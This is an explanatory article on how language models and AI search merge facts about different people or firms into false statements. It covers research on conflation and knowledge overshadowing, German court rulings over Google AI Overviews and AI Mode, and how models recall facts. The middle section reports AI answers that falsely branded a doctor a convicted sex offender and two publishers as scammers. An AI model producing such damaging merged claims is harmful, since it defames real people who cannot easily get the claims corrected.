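# How language models and AI search merge separate facts into false statements

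## What does it mean to merge separate facts into a false statement?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and search services now use them to write answers as well as to list links. Some of what these systems write is false, sometimes because they combine facts about different people, companies or events into a statement about one of them. No source supports the combined statement, even though each part of it comes from a real source.

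For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had Llama-2-13b-chat, a model Meta released in 2023, write a short biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has articles on two American sportsmen of that name. One was a swimmer, born in 1936, who won an Olympic silver medal in Melbourne. The other played and coached football and died in 1970. The model's biography gave a single Dick Hanley the swimmer's year of birth and the coach's year of death.

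Wikipedia supports each fact in the paragraph on its own, but neither man lived from 1936 to 1970. The coach was 41 when the swimmer was born, and the swimmer lived until 2022. A reader who had never heard of either man would think the swimmer died at 34.

This is conflation, which means joining facts that are true of different entities into a false statement about one entity. An entity is a particular person, organisation, place, work or event that a statement can be about. A paragraph can cover two people with the same name without conflating them. In the same experiment, a model wrote about Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Latter-day Saints born in 1838, and then about Joseph F. Smith, a Pennsylvania politician born in 1920, and its wording made clear that they were two men. Chiang and Lee tell the cases apart by counting the individuals a reader without outside knowledge would find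 in the text, then counting the real people the facts came from. Both counts are two for the Smiths, but in the Hanley text the reader finds one man and the facts come from two.

### How a model comes to state a fact

A language model reads and predicts text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The program picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the text reaches "Dick Hanley died in", some year has to follow. No separate step checks that the year belongs to the man the paragraph began with.

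The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of one, and it grows as the probability falls. The model's trained-in knowledge is what it can state after training without being given a document.

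*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tests what models learn about made-up people, such as James Frida Zhu, who works for a company called Global Dynamics and lives in Cairo. The researchers put each attribute into a template sentence, shuffled the sentences into a biography and trained models on the result. They then measured a model's loss on the attribute tokens, such as "Cairo" in the sentence about where Zhu lives. On this measure, a model knows a fact to the degree that it gives the right word a high probability after the right name. The parameters hold no separate record for each person that anyone could read.

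The model wrote the Hanley biography using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents for a question and the model answers from them instead of relying only on its training. Chiang and Lee split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages, fetched the five that best matched a request for a biography of that name, and instructed the model to use only those passages and to cite them. They kept the article titles, including any bracketed label such as "(swimmer)", so that the model could tell people with the same name apart.

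AI search, such as Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode, applies the same idea to web pages. A search service retrieves some pages, and a model writes an answer from them. Even an ordinary question can lead to a mixture of entities. For example, *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) mentions a web search for the date of "ACL 2024" that returns both the Austin City Limits music festival, held in October, and the Association for Computational Linguistics conference, held in August. A good answer gives both dates and identifies the event for each.

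False or unsupported output is generally called hallucination. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that looks credible but is either factually wrong or unfaithful to the text the model was given. Conflation is one kind of hallucination, though it fits this definition a little awkwardly. Each fact in the Hanley biography agrees with Wikipedia, but together they describe a man who never existed.

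### The kinds of conflation

A text can merge two or more entities because they have the same name, as the Hanleys do. Another biography in Chiang and Lee's set combines facts about three men. It describes John Hemming as a historian and explorer, born in 1935, who attended Clapham Grammar School and earned a physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford.

A merger is easier to notice when the combined facts contradict each other. Lee and colleagues use the term "merged answer" for an answer that lists several facts without saying whom each one describes, and they consider it the most troublesome of their categories. One of their test questions asks in which state Judge Day was born, and the documents cover three judges with that name, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. An answer that gave Judge Day two birthplaces would at least puzzle a reader, since a person has only one. But if an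 answer combined one man's birth year with another's death year, the two facts wouldn't contradict each other.

Models can also merge entities with quite different names when those entities share a role or circumstances. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked the open model OLMo-7b for outstanding female AI scientists. The answer included Fei-Fei Li, who fits the description, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are male AI scientists, and Emine Saner, a journalist. Each of these three fits only part of the description. OLMo-7b is a small model from early 2024, so the list illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how current systems behave. Zhang and colleagues call the result an amalgamated hallucination, a false statement made by mingling true ones, and they found that models produce it even when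 all the training text is true.

In a merger based on association, a model attributes one person's deeds to someone else who appears in the same articles. For example, a newspaper might name the journalist who covered a fraud trial, and a model might later describe the journalist as the fraudster. The two people share a set of articles, but not a name or a role. Grammatically, this resembles what linguists call an agent-patient swap, in which the one who acts and the one acted upon change places. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), which sorts the errors in machine-written news summaries, counts such swaps among its "entity errors".

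The same category covers errors in which an attribute moves from one entity to another in the same text. Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate their categories with a short passage reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, and that a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely in the year of writing. One faulty summary says the FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024), which uses their categories, describes swapped entities as the typical source of entity errors. Attributes can also move between events, as in another faulty summary that dates the vaccine's approval to 2014, the year of the outbreak.

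Finally, a false relation can join two true facts. Chiang and Lee give the deliberately absurd example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are correct, and only the word "because" is wrong. This is a looser case than the others, since neither fact is attached to the wrong subject, and Chiang and Lee left it out of their measurements. The false link is usually less absurd in real text. For example, one faulty summary of the vaccine passage wrongly puts human trials before the sequencing of the virus's DNA.

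### What conflation is not

A model can also invent something entirely. Xu and colleagues give the example of the "Sapphire Lattice", an underwater crystal network that supposedly turns tropical seas turquoise. Inventions can also involve real people. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about famous meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Some models described the meetings anyway. For three of those models, the researchers searched large collections of training text and found that the two names rarely occurred in the same document, so there was probably no source for the model to garble.

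Repeating a source's mistake is also different from merging separate facts. Ravichander and colleagues point out that training text can contain both accurate news reports of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya. A model that reproduces the Kenyan story has copied a false statement that was already in its training text.

An outdated fact was once true of the same entity. A model asked where Lionel Messi plays now may answer Barcelona, where he played for many years. Xu and colleagues give this as an example of a failure to recall the right fact.

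These differences determine which kind of check will work. A search for the Sapphire Lattice finds nothing outside the model's own output, which is enough to show that the model made it up. A better source shows that the claim about Kenya is wrong, and a more recent one does the same for the claim about Messi. But a search for Dick Hanley finds real articles with the same years as the biography. Long texts are usually scored by breaking them into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and counting how many a reference work supports. The Hanley biography scores 100% by that method. Citations can also miss the error, because each sentence can have a source that supports it even when the sources describe different men. Chiang and Lee make this point in principle, since the models in their own data cited too poorly for it to arise. They devised a stricter score, D-FActScore,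 which checks facts that seem to concern one person against one person's article.

Some conflations are easier to catch. The claim that the FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 is false on its own, and so is the claim that Bengio is a woman. A checker who looks up either will find the error, because the name in the claim refers to only one entity. Errors involving shared names are harder to catch, because a claim like "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of one person with that name. False relations are also harder to catch. Splitting the sentence about Mount Fuji into atomic facts removes the "because", and the remaining facts are correct.

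Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that software has more trouble identifying errors that combine real facts than errors that invent details. They trained a detector to label the errors in a text by type and tested it on 2,248 samples. Based on their reported recall rates, it correctly labeled 55 of 74 invented entities, but only 9 of 54 cases in the class that includes confusion between individuals, events or time periods. It labeled many of the missed cases as having no error. This evidence is only suggestive, because the class is small and also includes omitted details and muddled causes, and because the errors were artificial, inserted into correct text by GPT-4o.

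### Where the border is unclear

None of these classifications has a category for conflation, because they sort errors by other features. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) classifies errors by which part of the sentence is wrong: an entity, a relation, or the whole sentence. In one of its examples, the founder of Indonesia's National Awakening Party becomes the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan. This counts as an entity error whether the second party is real or made up. Pagnoni and colleagues likewise put the COVID-19 approval under entities and the approval dated to 2014 under circumstances, although both errors assign to one thing an attribute that is true of another. Xu and colleagues classify an error in one atomic fact as faulty recall and an error that spans several as faulty inference. A conflation can fall into either class, and their detector often mistook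 one class for the other.

Invention is also harder to recognise than the Sapphire Lattice suggests. Models that write code sometimes call on packages that are not in Python's official index, which looks like fabrication. Ravichander and colleagues searched for these package names in training text. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they found 28 of 73. Meta has not published the training data for Llama-3-70B, so they searched a public web collection as a likely stand-in and found 21 of 29. Some of the names belonged to a file in someone's own project, while others were functions in a different package or came from a program in another language. A package that seems invented when checked against the index can therefore be a real name taken out of its setting, which is close to conflation.

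The same uncertainty applies to ordinary facts about people. Ravichander and colleagues found that when models gave the wrong college for US senators, the right one was commonly in the training text, so missing information wasn't the main cause. The wrong college may have come from another senator's biography or may merely have been a likely-sounding one, and the answer would read the same either way.

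## What happened in the documented cases?

If an AI system names the wrong college for a senator, nobody may ever learn where the error came from. People whom a search engine falsely accuses of a crime have more reason to find out whose story was attached to their name. The fullest records come from Germany, where judges have ruled on AI search answers several times since September 2025.

### The professor in Aachen

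On 28 August 2026, a colleague alerted a German doctor that searching Google for his name and "Freistellung", the German word for releasing an employee from his duties, produced a long answer about him in AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's account of the case, describes him as a chief physician and professor at a university hospital who had held the post until the end of June. His field was neuroradiology, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal.

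The answer read like a news report. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), it contained the claims that the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, that the hospital had suspended and dismissed him, that a court had given him a suspended sentence for sexual coercion, and that he had received a six-figure settlement from his employer. None of this had happened, and nobody had filed a criminal complaint against him.

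The criminal case was real, but the defendant was another former university professor. The judges in Aachen stated that they already knew the case had concerned someone else. Schebitz adds that the defendant had apparently held a senior post at the same hospital, though the evidence for this is weaker. If it is right, the two men had the same title and had left the same employer. Neither Pfitzer nor Schebitz says that they shared a name. The newspaper articles that Google linked as sources did not contain the doctor's name.

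A Search Engine Journal writer guesses that the doctor's public record gave no reason for his departure, so a system that had to explain it used the nearest available explanation, which was about another man. The writer labels this as opinion, says he cannot show that it happened inside AI Mode, and notes that the court made no such finding.

The doctor wrote to Google explaining the mistake the same day his colleague told him about it. Google replied in mid-September that it would take no action. His lawyers sent a formal warning on 15 September, but that changed nothing either. Other search terms brought up further versions of the story. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*, which draws on reports in the German outlets Beck-Aktuell and The Decoder, mentions the words for "termination" and "court proceedings" among these terms and describes the results as equally detailed.

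On 24 September, less than four weeks after the colleague's warning, the Aachen regional court prohibited three versions of the text, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges acted without hearing Google first, according to *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, a note on the order by the law firm Löffel Abrar. They relied on the doctor's sworn statement and on what they already knew of the criminal case. The order is interim, and Google can still contest it.

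### The two publishers in Munich

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche", meaning a scam. Google's autocomplete suggests that word to anyone who types the shop's name. The AI Overview above the results began with a yes and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. Six days later, a similar search produced a different text that also began with a yes.

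The publisher and a subsidiary sued, and the judgment of the Munich I regional court (LG München I, 2026) lists the claims in the two overviews. According to the first, the publishers lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, failed to unlock digital content, and changed their names and web addresses to be hard to trace. According to the second, the shop charged people for directory entries and "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place. Both overviews also linked the publishers by name to other businesses.

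Google gave the same source for both overviews, a law firm's article that warned readers about one of those other businesses and had nothing to do with the publishers. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with those firms, and Google offered no specific evidence against it. The German news agency dpa reported in *Falsche Behauptungen*, printed in Rhein-Zeitung, that the AI had mixed information about other, genuinely dubious companies with the plaintiffs.

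That description best fits the prohibited claim about telephone calls. The claim evidently came from the law firm's article, which the overview linked to and which was about someone else. The origin of the claims about unanswered letters and locked content is less certain. Google submitted reviews of the publisher itself, in which customers complained of unfriendly service and of not receiving subscriptions they had paid for. Some of the accusations may therefore have started as complaints about the publisher.

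The judges still prohibited those claims because German law requires whoever makes a factual claim that damages someone's reputation to prove that it is true. Reviews by unknown users were not sufficient proof. The injunction therefore covers several statements that the court treated as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings, although no one had traced them to another firm.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning on 2 February, by letter and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a text that was similar in its main points, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

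Later overviews for the same search contained a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that came up in similar contexts. Google's lawyers told the court that a machine-learning revision had made the old text unavailable, and argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition. The judges disagreed, because the overviews varied from one search to the next and, even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the old claims would reappear. Only a binding promise with a penalty attached would have removed that risk, and Google had not given one.

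### A court reporter, and two errors of another kind

In an earlier case, in 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had spent years covering. Search Engine Journal attributes the error to his bylines, which placed his name beside the crimes. That would make it a merger by association. The explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference from the output and the articles.

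If that explanation is correct, the Bernklau error arose differently from the one in Aachen. Bernklau's name appeared in the articles because he wrote them, and the system mistook his role in the story. The Aachen doctor's name did not appear in the linked articles, so something else must have connected him with the events.

In two further German cases, an AI Overview was false, but nobody has shown that it merged two entities. On 29 September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an injunction over an overview which claimed that customers had sharply criticised a company. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the company denied any factual basis for this, that Google ignored its request to remove the text, and that Google could not produce sound sources in court. The criticism may have been about another business, or the model may have invented it, but the reported facts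 include no evidence of a second company.

The other case is from Frankfurt, where a group of doctors objected to an AI Overview that wrongly described how surgeons perform an operation. They relied on competition law because they expected fewer people to visit their own pages. Their application failed, but according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the judgment signals that false search information can justify an injunction in other circumstances. The doctors had a harder argument to make than the publishers because the error concerned a medical procedure and damaged nobody's reputation.

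### Why the judges treated the answers as Google's own

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the court's theory of liability far from ordinary. The theory relies on German law's distinction between direct and indirect "Störer", or interferers. A direct Störer causes an infringement and must stop it even if he is not at fault. An indirect Störer contributes to someone else's infringement and has narrower duties.

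Google wanted the judges to put it in the second group, where search engines normally belong. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held in 2018 that a search engine operator need not check pages before listing them. Its duties begin when someone gives it specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that a duty to check every page would make search engines unworkable, and that people need them to find things on the internet.

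The Munich judges refused Google that protection on two grounds. First, the overviews affirmed the searcher's suspicion, then listed the features of the supposed scam, and ended with advice on what to do, a structure that none of the linked pages had. Second, Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

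The judges gave more weight to the other ground, which applies to conflation in particular. The overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the dubious firms. That connection first appeared in Google's text, so the statement could only be Google's.

An operator cannot easily check whether a stranger's web page is accurate, but it can compare its own text with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges noted that Google had not done so even after the complaints. They also considered whom else the publishers could have sued. The law firm had written accurately about another business, and the claim did not appear on the other pages either. If Google too had to act only on obvious violations, a person harmed by a less obvious merger of facts would have no one to sue.

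Google also argued that users could see from the links that the overview was based on other people's pages, could check those pages, and generally knew not to trust AI output blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but denied that this helped Google. German courts have long protected people from misleading front-page headlines even when the article inside corrects them, because many readers never read the article. In the court's view, an AI Overview is likewise complete in itself, and these overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the function would lose much of its purpose if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

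Pew Research figures, which Search Engine Journal cites in its discussion of the two rulings, support the court's view of how people behave. Users clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of the searches that produced one. Clicking might not have exposed the error anyway, because a reader who opened the articles behind the Aachen answer would have found a detailed story that never named the doctor. The missing name is weaker evidence against the answer than a contradiction would be, since newspapers often withhold the name of an accused person.

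Google could also invoke freedom of expression, which in Germany protects even harsh and poorly founded opinions. The Munich judges treated the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion for this purpose, but gave it little weight because it rested on a false connection and an algorithm had produced it. They wrote that offering AI search was mainly a business activity and did not express anyone's convictions.

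The Aachen court applied this approach to AI Mode, adopting the Munich court's description of such output as "independent, new, and substantive statements", in Search Engine Journal's translation. It did not have to deal with opinions, because evidence can settle whether an employer has suspended someone or a court has convicted him. The judges also thought the check would have been easy, writing that Google would have found the claims were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This seems a weaker test than the one the Munich judges had in mind, because a model's agreement with an objection does not verify it. A comparison with the linked articles would have shown that they did not mention the doctor.

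None of the three courts decided whether Google is liable before anyone complains. In the Munich case, the publishers had complained by email and through the online form, so the judges left open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint. In the Aachen case, Pfitzer counts two notices, one from the doctor and one from his lawyers. The Hamburg court attributed the overview directly to Google, but made Google's duty to react depend on a specific, documented complaint. All three rulings are interim injunctions, which forbid repetition and do not deal with compensation.

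### The contrary decision in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) described the same Google products quite differently and rejected a perfume company's application. The company had objected to answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode that listed cheap imitations of its scents, known as "dupes", and linked to the shops selling them. It argued that Google was using its trademarks.

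To infringe a trademark under EU law, a company must itself use the sign. This requires active conduct, some control over the use, and including the sign in its own commercial communication. An online marketplace does not automatically use a protected name when its customers put that name in their offers. The Berlin judges applied the same reasoning to AI answers. In their view, Google summarises pages that advertise the imitations, but it does not steer the summary's content or give the impression that the text is part of its own marketing. They considered that Google only creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

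This is hard to reconcile with the Munich judges' view that Google alone can influence the algorithms and must answer for what they produce. But the two courts were answering different questions. The Berlin case depended on the meaning of "use" in trademark law, and the perfume company had expressly said it was not relying on any failure by Google to act after a warning. The facts also differed. Search Engine Journal notes that the Berlin answers accurately repeated what other sites had published, while the answers in Munich and Aachen contained connections that no source had made.

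According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, both decisions follow the principle that a provider loses most of the special protection of search engines if its AI output counts as its own statement. The courts differ on when it does. On this reading, a faithful summary could remain other people's content, while one that conflates facts becomes the provider's own. No court has put the rule in those words, but it would fit both results. Under this rule, the more a system mixes its sources, the more clearly its operator would be responsible for the output.

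### What no higher court has settled

After the Munich judgment, Google said it invested heavily in the quality of AI Overviews so that the vast majority of answers would be correct. It also announced an appeal, but no appeal court ruled on the case. According to The Decoder's reporting, which Xataka relays, the parties settled out of court, and neither Google nor the publisher would say whether money was paid or why the case had ended. The Munich judgment, which the Aachen court relied on, is therefore a first-instance decision, as is the Berlin one.

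On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a consumer association's claim over false statements by a chatbot on a medical practice's website. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the decision as not yet final in June, with leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. If that court takes the case, its view of who is responsible for a chatbot's statements could also matter for AI search.

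In the United States, the dispute centres instead on Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. Search Engine Journal reports that no US court has squarely decided whether the statute also covers text that the service's own model writes. The Munich argument would bear directly on this question, because if no website made the claim, it is hard to say who else provided it. But a US judge could take the Berlin court's view and treat the answer as a new way of presenting other people's pages, and a broad reading of the statute would then protect the operator.

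### What the cases share

In the Aachen and Munich cases, the search service linked to a source that did not name the victim. The link made the claim look documented, and nothing in the source contradicted it, so a reader had to notice that the name was missing. Both answers were also hard to disown in court because anyone could open the source and look for the name.

Both searches also contained a leading word: one paired a name with "suspension" or "release from duties", and the other with "scam". Each time, the answer confirmed the suspicion with a coherent story built from facts about another person or business. The published judgment omits most of the Munich firms' names, so it is unclear how similar they were. The doctor and the other professor seem to have shared a profession and an employer. Bernklau's only connection to the people he wrote about was that his name appeared with theirs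 in a newspaper.

Complaints had little effect on their own. The publishers were referred to a form, and a similar text appeared eight days after their first letter. The doctor's complaint was rejected. Because these services generate a new text for each search, a person who has one version removed can find the same accusation in other words. For this reason, the Aachen order covers three versions, and the Munich judges did not consider the matter settled just because a text had disappeared.

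These cases do not show what conflation is typically like. Each is on record because the error was harmful, somebody noticed it, and the victim had the means to pursue it. The doctor did not find the answer himself, and AI Mode might have kept describing him as a convicted man if a colleague had not typed in that combination of words. The error was also unusually easy to prove, since the judges happened to know about the other man's trial.

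The law further limits which conflations appear in court rulings. The Munich court did not prohibit the overview's claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collection company. The claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. If the overview had taken this fact from another firm, the ruling let the error stand. A doctor wrongly credited with a colleague's prize would have little reason to sue, even though the answer would be as much a conflation as the one in Aachen.

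## How does a model merge facts it learned in training?

In the German cases, a search service fetched web pages before its model wrote anything. A model can also merge facts using only what it learned in training. For example, OLMo-7b listed Yann LeCun among outstanding female AI scientists, though the prompt hadn't mentioned him. Researchers have traced part of how small models get from a question to a learned fact, which can help explain errors like this.

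### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token's vector to another's through separate units called heads, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each vector on its own. Both parts add their results to the existing vectors. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

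In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced facts through this process in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Each prompt named a subject and a relation but left out the answer, as in "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

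Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name. In the early layers, the MLPs add many things associated with the subject to that token's vector. In a prompt like the one about Beats Music, where the name comes before the question, the question can't affect this step, because a token's vector can't draw on later tokens. To find out what a vector contained, the researchers computed logits from it before the last layer and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Some of the rest seem to be associated with similar subjects. The vector for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, gave high scores to "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also to "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

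Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Attention heads in the later layers then use this information to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. The researchers tested this order by blocking attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and later layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the main effect in earlier layers.

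Geva and colleagues saw attention heads extract the attribute in about 70% of the predictions, so the model produced even some correct answers another way. The details also depend on the model's design. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more than the MLPs in Alibaba's Qwen models.

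Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at the last step, mainly in a model called Pythia-2.8b, and found that the model selects an answer by adding up several partial contributions. Each part of a transformer adds to the same vector, so they could split an answer's logit into contributions from individual heads, and split each head's contribution by the words it came from. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads draw on the subject and raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome". Others draw on the relation and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, largely regardless of the subject. Some heads do both, and the MLPs at the last token also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" wins because the subject and the relation both raise its score, although most of the individual parts could not have produced the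 answer alone.

The heads that draw on the subject add their attribute regardless of the question. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still raises the score of "basketball". This usually does no harm, because the relation doesn't also raise that score. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training doesn't remove these misfires because softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so a little support for a wrong answer barely increases the training loss when the right answer is well ahead.

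### How a sum can favour half an answer

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a program that has to recognise multiples of 6. It could memorise them, or it could add up the results of two simpler tests. With the second method, a number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, and the program then subtracts 1.5. A total above zero means the number is a multiple of 6. The number 12 passes both tests and scores 0.5, while 4 passes only one and scores −0.5.

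The method depends on how much each test counts. If the test for 2 were worth two points, the number 4 would score 0.5, and the program would classify it as a multiple of 6. Both tests would still be correct, but passing the test for 2 would be enough by itself.

Something similar may happen when a question contains two conditions. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chat model answered "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that "machine learning" adds 5 to Bengio's logit and "African" adds nothing, while each adds 2 to the logit of a less prominent African researcher. The totals are then 5 and 4, and softmax makes Bengio about 2.7 times as likely as the researcher who meets both conditions.

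*Summing Up The Facts* does not establish this directly. Its prompts give a name and require an attribute, whereas the question about African researchers gives attributes and requires a name. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the route from a name to an attribute does not work in reverse, which would partly explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". They also used a small, handwritten set of facts and kept only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer in its top ten. In larger models, they found early signs that relation heads attend more to the subject.

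*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) states the idea in a more general form that does not depend on the direction of the question. It treats the prompt as a collection of fragments, each associated more or less strongly with each possible answer. If the true and false answers are about equally common overall, the model gives the false one when its associations with the fragments add up to more. In practice, a single fragment often outweighs all the others. The same account covers questions in which no fragment is strongly associated with either answer. The model's output would then be closer to invention than to a merger of facts.

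### Knowledge overshadowing

Knowledge overshadowing occurs when a more frequent fact suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording. Zhang and colleagues introduced the term in 2024 for prompts with several conditions. In their definition, one condition overshadows another if removing the second from the prompt barely changes the model's answer. For the question about African researchers, this would mean that the word "African" makes almost no difference to the answer.

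A year later, much of the same team made this measurable. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compare two sets of statements that share some words. For example, "Happy New" continues with "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" continues with "Day". "Happy" is the shared token, while "New" and "Groundhog" are distinctive tokens, which determine the right continuation. If "Happy New Year" appeared far more often in training, the model may respond mainly to "Happy" and write "Happy Groundhog Year", which combines words from the two correct phrases.

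Relative popularity, P, measures how uneven the two sets are. If the training data contain m statements of the more popular kind and n of the rarer kind, then P = m/n. Because only the ratio matters, even a fact that appears often in the training data can be displaced by one that appears more often.

Relative length, L, is the combined length of a prompt's shared and distinctive tokens divided by the length of the distinctive ones. L is higher when the distinctive tokens make up a smaller part of the prompt. The main example in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The distinctive word is "singer", while the other six words would fit a statement about a politician equally well. Counting each word as one token, L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. If the prompt asked for an opera singer, the distinctive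 part would have two words, L would fall to (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and the theory predicts fewer errors.

These definitions would also fit two people with the same name. In "When did the swimmer Dick Hanley die?", only "swimmer" rules out the coach, so L is again 7. A model trained on much more text about the coach might answer 1970. The experiments did not include such pairs, so this extension of the theory is still untested.

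The third quantity, R, is the relative hallucination rate. It is the rate at which the model gives the popular answer when that answer is wrong (the hallucination rate, HR), divided by the rate at which it gives the popular answer when that answer is right (the recall rate, RR). For example, with 500 prompts for popular facts and 100 for rarer ones, P is 5. If the model gives the popular answer to 450 of the 500 prompts where it is right and 45 of the 100 where it is wrong, RR is 0.9, HR is 0.45, and R = HR/RR = 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

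The division corrects for models that have not learned even the popular facts. If a model gave the popular answer to only 30% of the popular prompts and 27% of the rarer ones, HR would look low, but R would be 0.9 because the distinctive tokens had almost no influence. R does not count other kinds of mistakes, so in the first example, any number of the remaining 55 rarer prompts could have wrong answers without changing R.

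### Training on true statements only

To see whether imbalance alone causes these errors, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly chosen tokens. Each statement combined a shared sequence, a distinctive sequence and an answer. No statement contradicted another, and the distinctive sequence always determined the answer, so a model that learned every pairing would make no errors.

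The researchers varied one quantity at a time. P ranged from 2:1 to 100:1, with 100 separate groups of statements at each ratio, and L ranged from 1:1 to 100:1. They kept each ratio at 5:1 when they were not varying it. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and models of several other designs, the largest of which was a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

R rose linearly with the logarithm of each of the three quantities, so each doubling of a quantity added the same amount to R. For popularity, the formula is R = α log(P/P_c), where α and P_c are constants estimated from the data. The formulas for length and model size have the same form but their own constants. If raising the popularity ratio from 10:1 to 20:1 added ten percentage points to R, raising it from 20:1 to 40:1 would add another ten. The first few repetitions of a popular fact therefore interfere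 with its rival more than the same number added later.

The formula cannot hold for every value of P, because a logarithm keeps growing and R has a practical ceiling near 100%. In 2024 experiments with synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues had already measured a rate for Llama-2-7B of 78.5% at 10:1 and 100% at 100:1.

The artificial data were also much simpler than ordinary text. The paper gives their size as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, while developers train large models on trillions. Real documents state a fact in many wordings and surround it with related facts, which might help a model distinguish two similar statements. The researchers used random tokens because nobody can count those wordings exactly.

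### From random tokens to English

Next, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the law also predicts errors in English. They fine-tuned existing models with up to 13 billion parameters, which means they continued the models' training on a smaller, specialised set of text. The text was mostly made-up facts about times, places, people's gender and the order of events, so that the models could not answer from earlier knowledge. The researchers predicted R using the lines they had found with random tokens, without adjusting the law to the new results.

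The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, or about four percentage points if the true rate was 50%. This is a good result for a formula derived from meaningless sequences, and it suggests the pattern is unlikely to be just a quirk of random data. But the researchers built the English datasets the same way, with the same fixed ratios between two competing answers, so the test provides little evidence about text in which they did not control the ratios.

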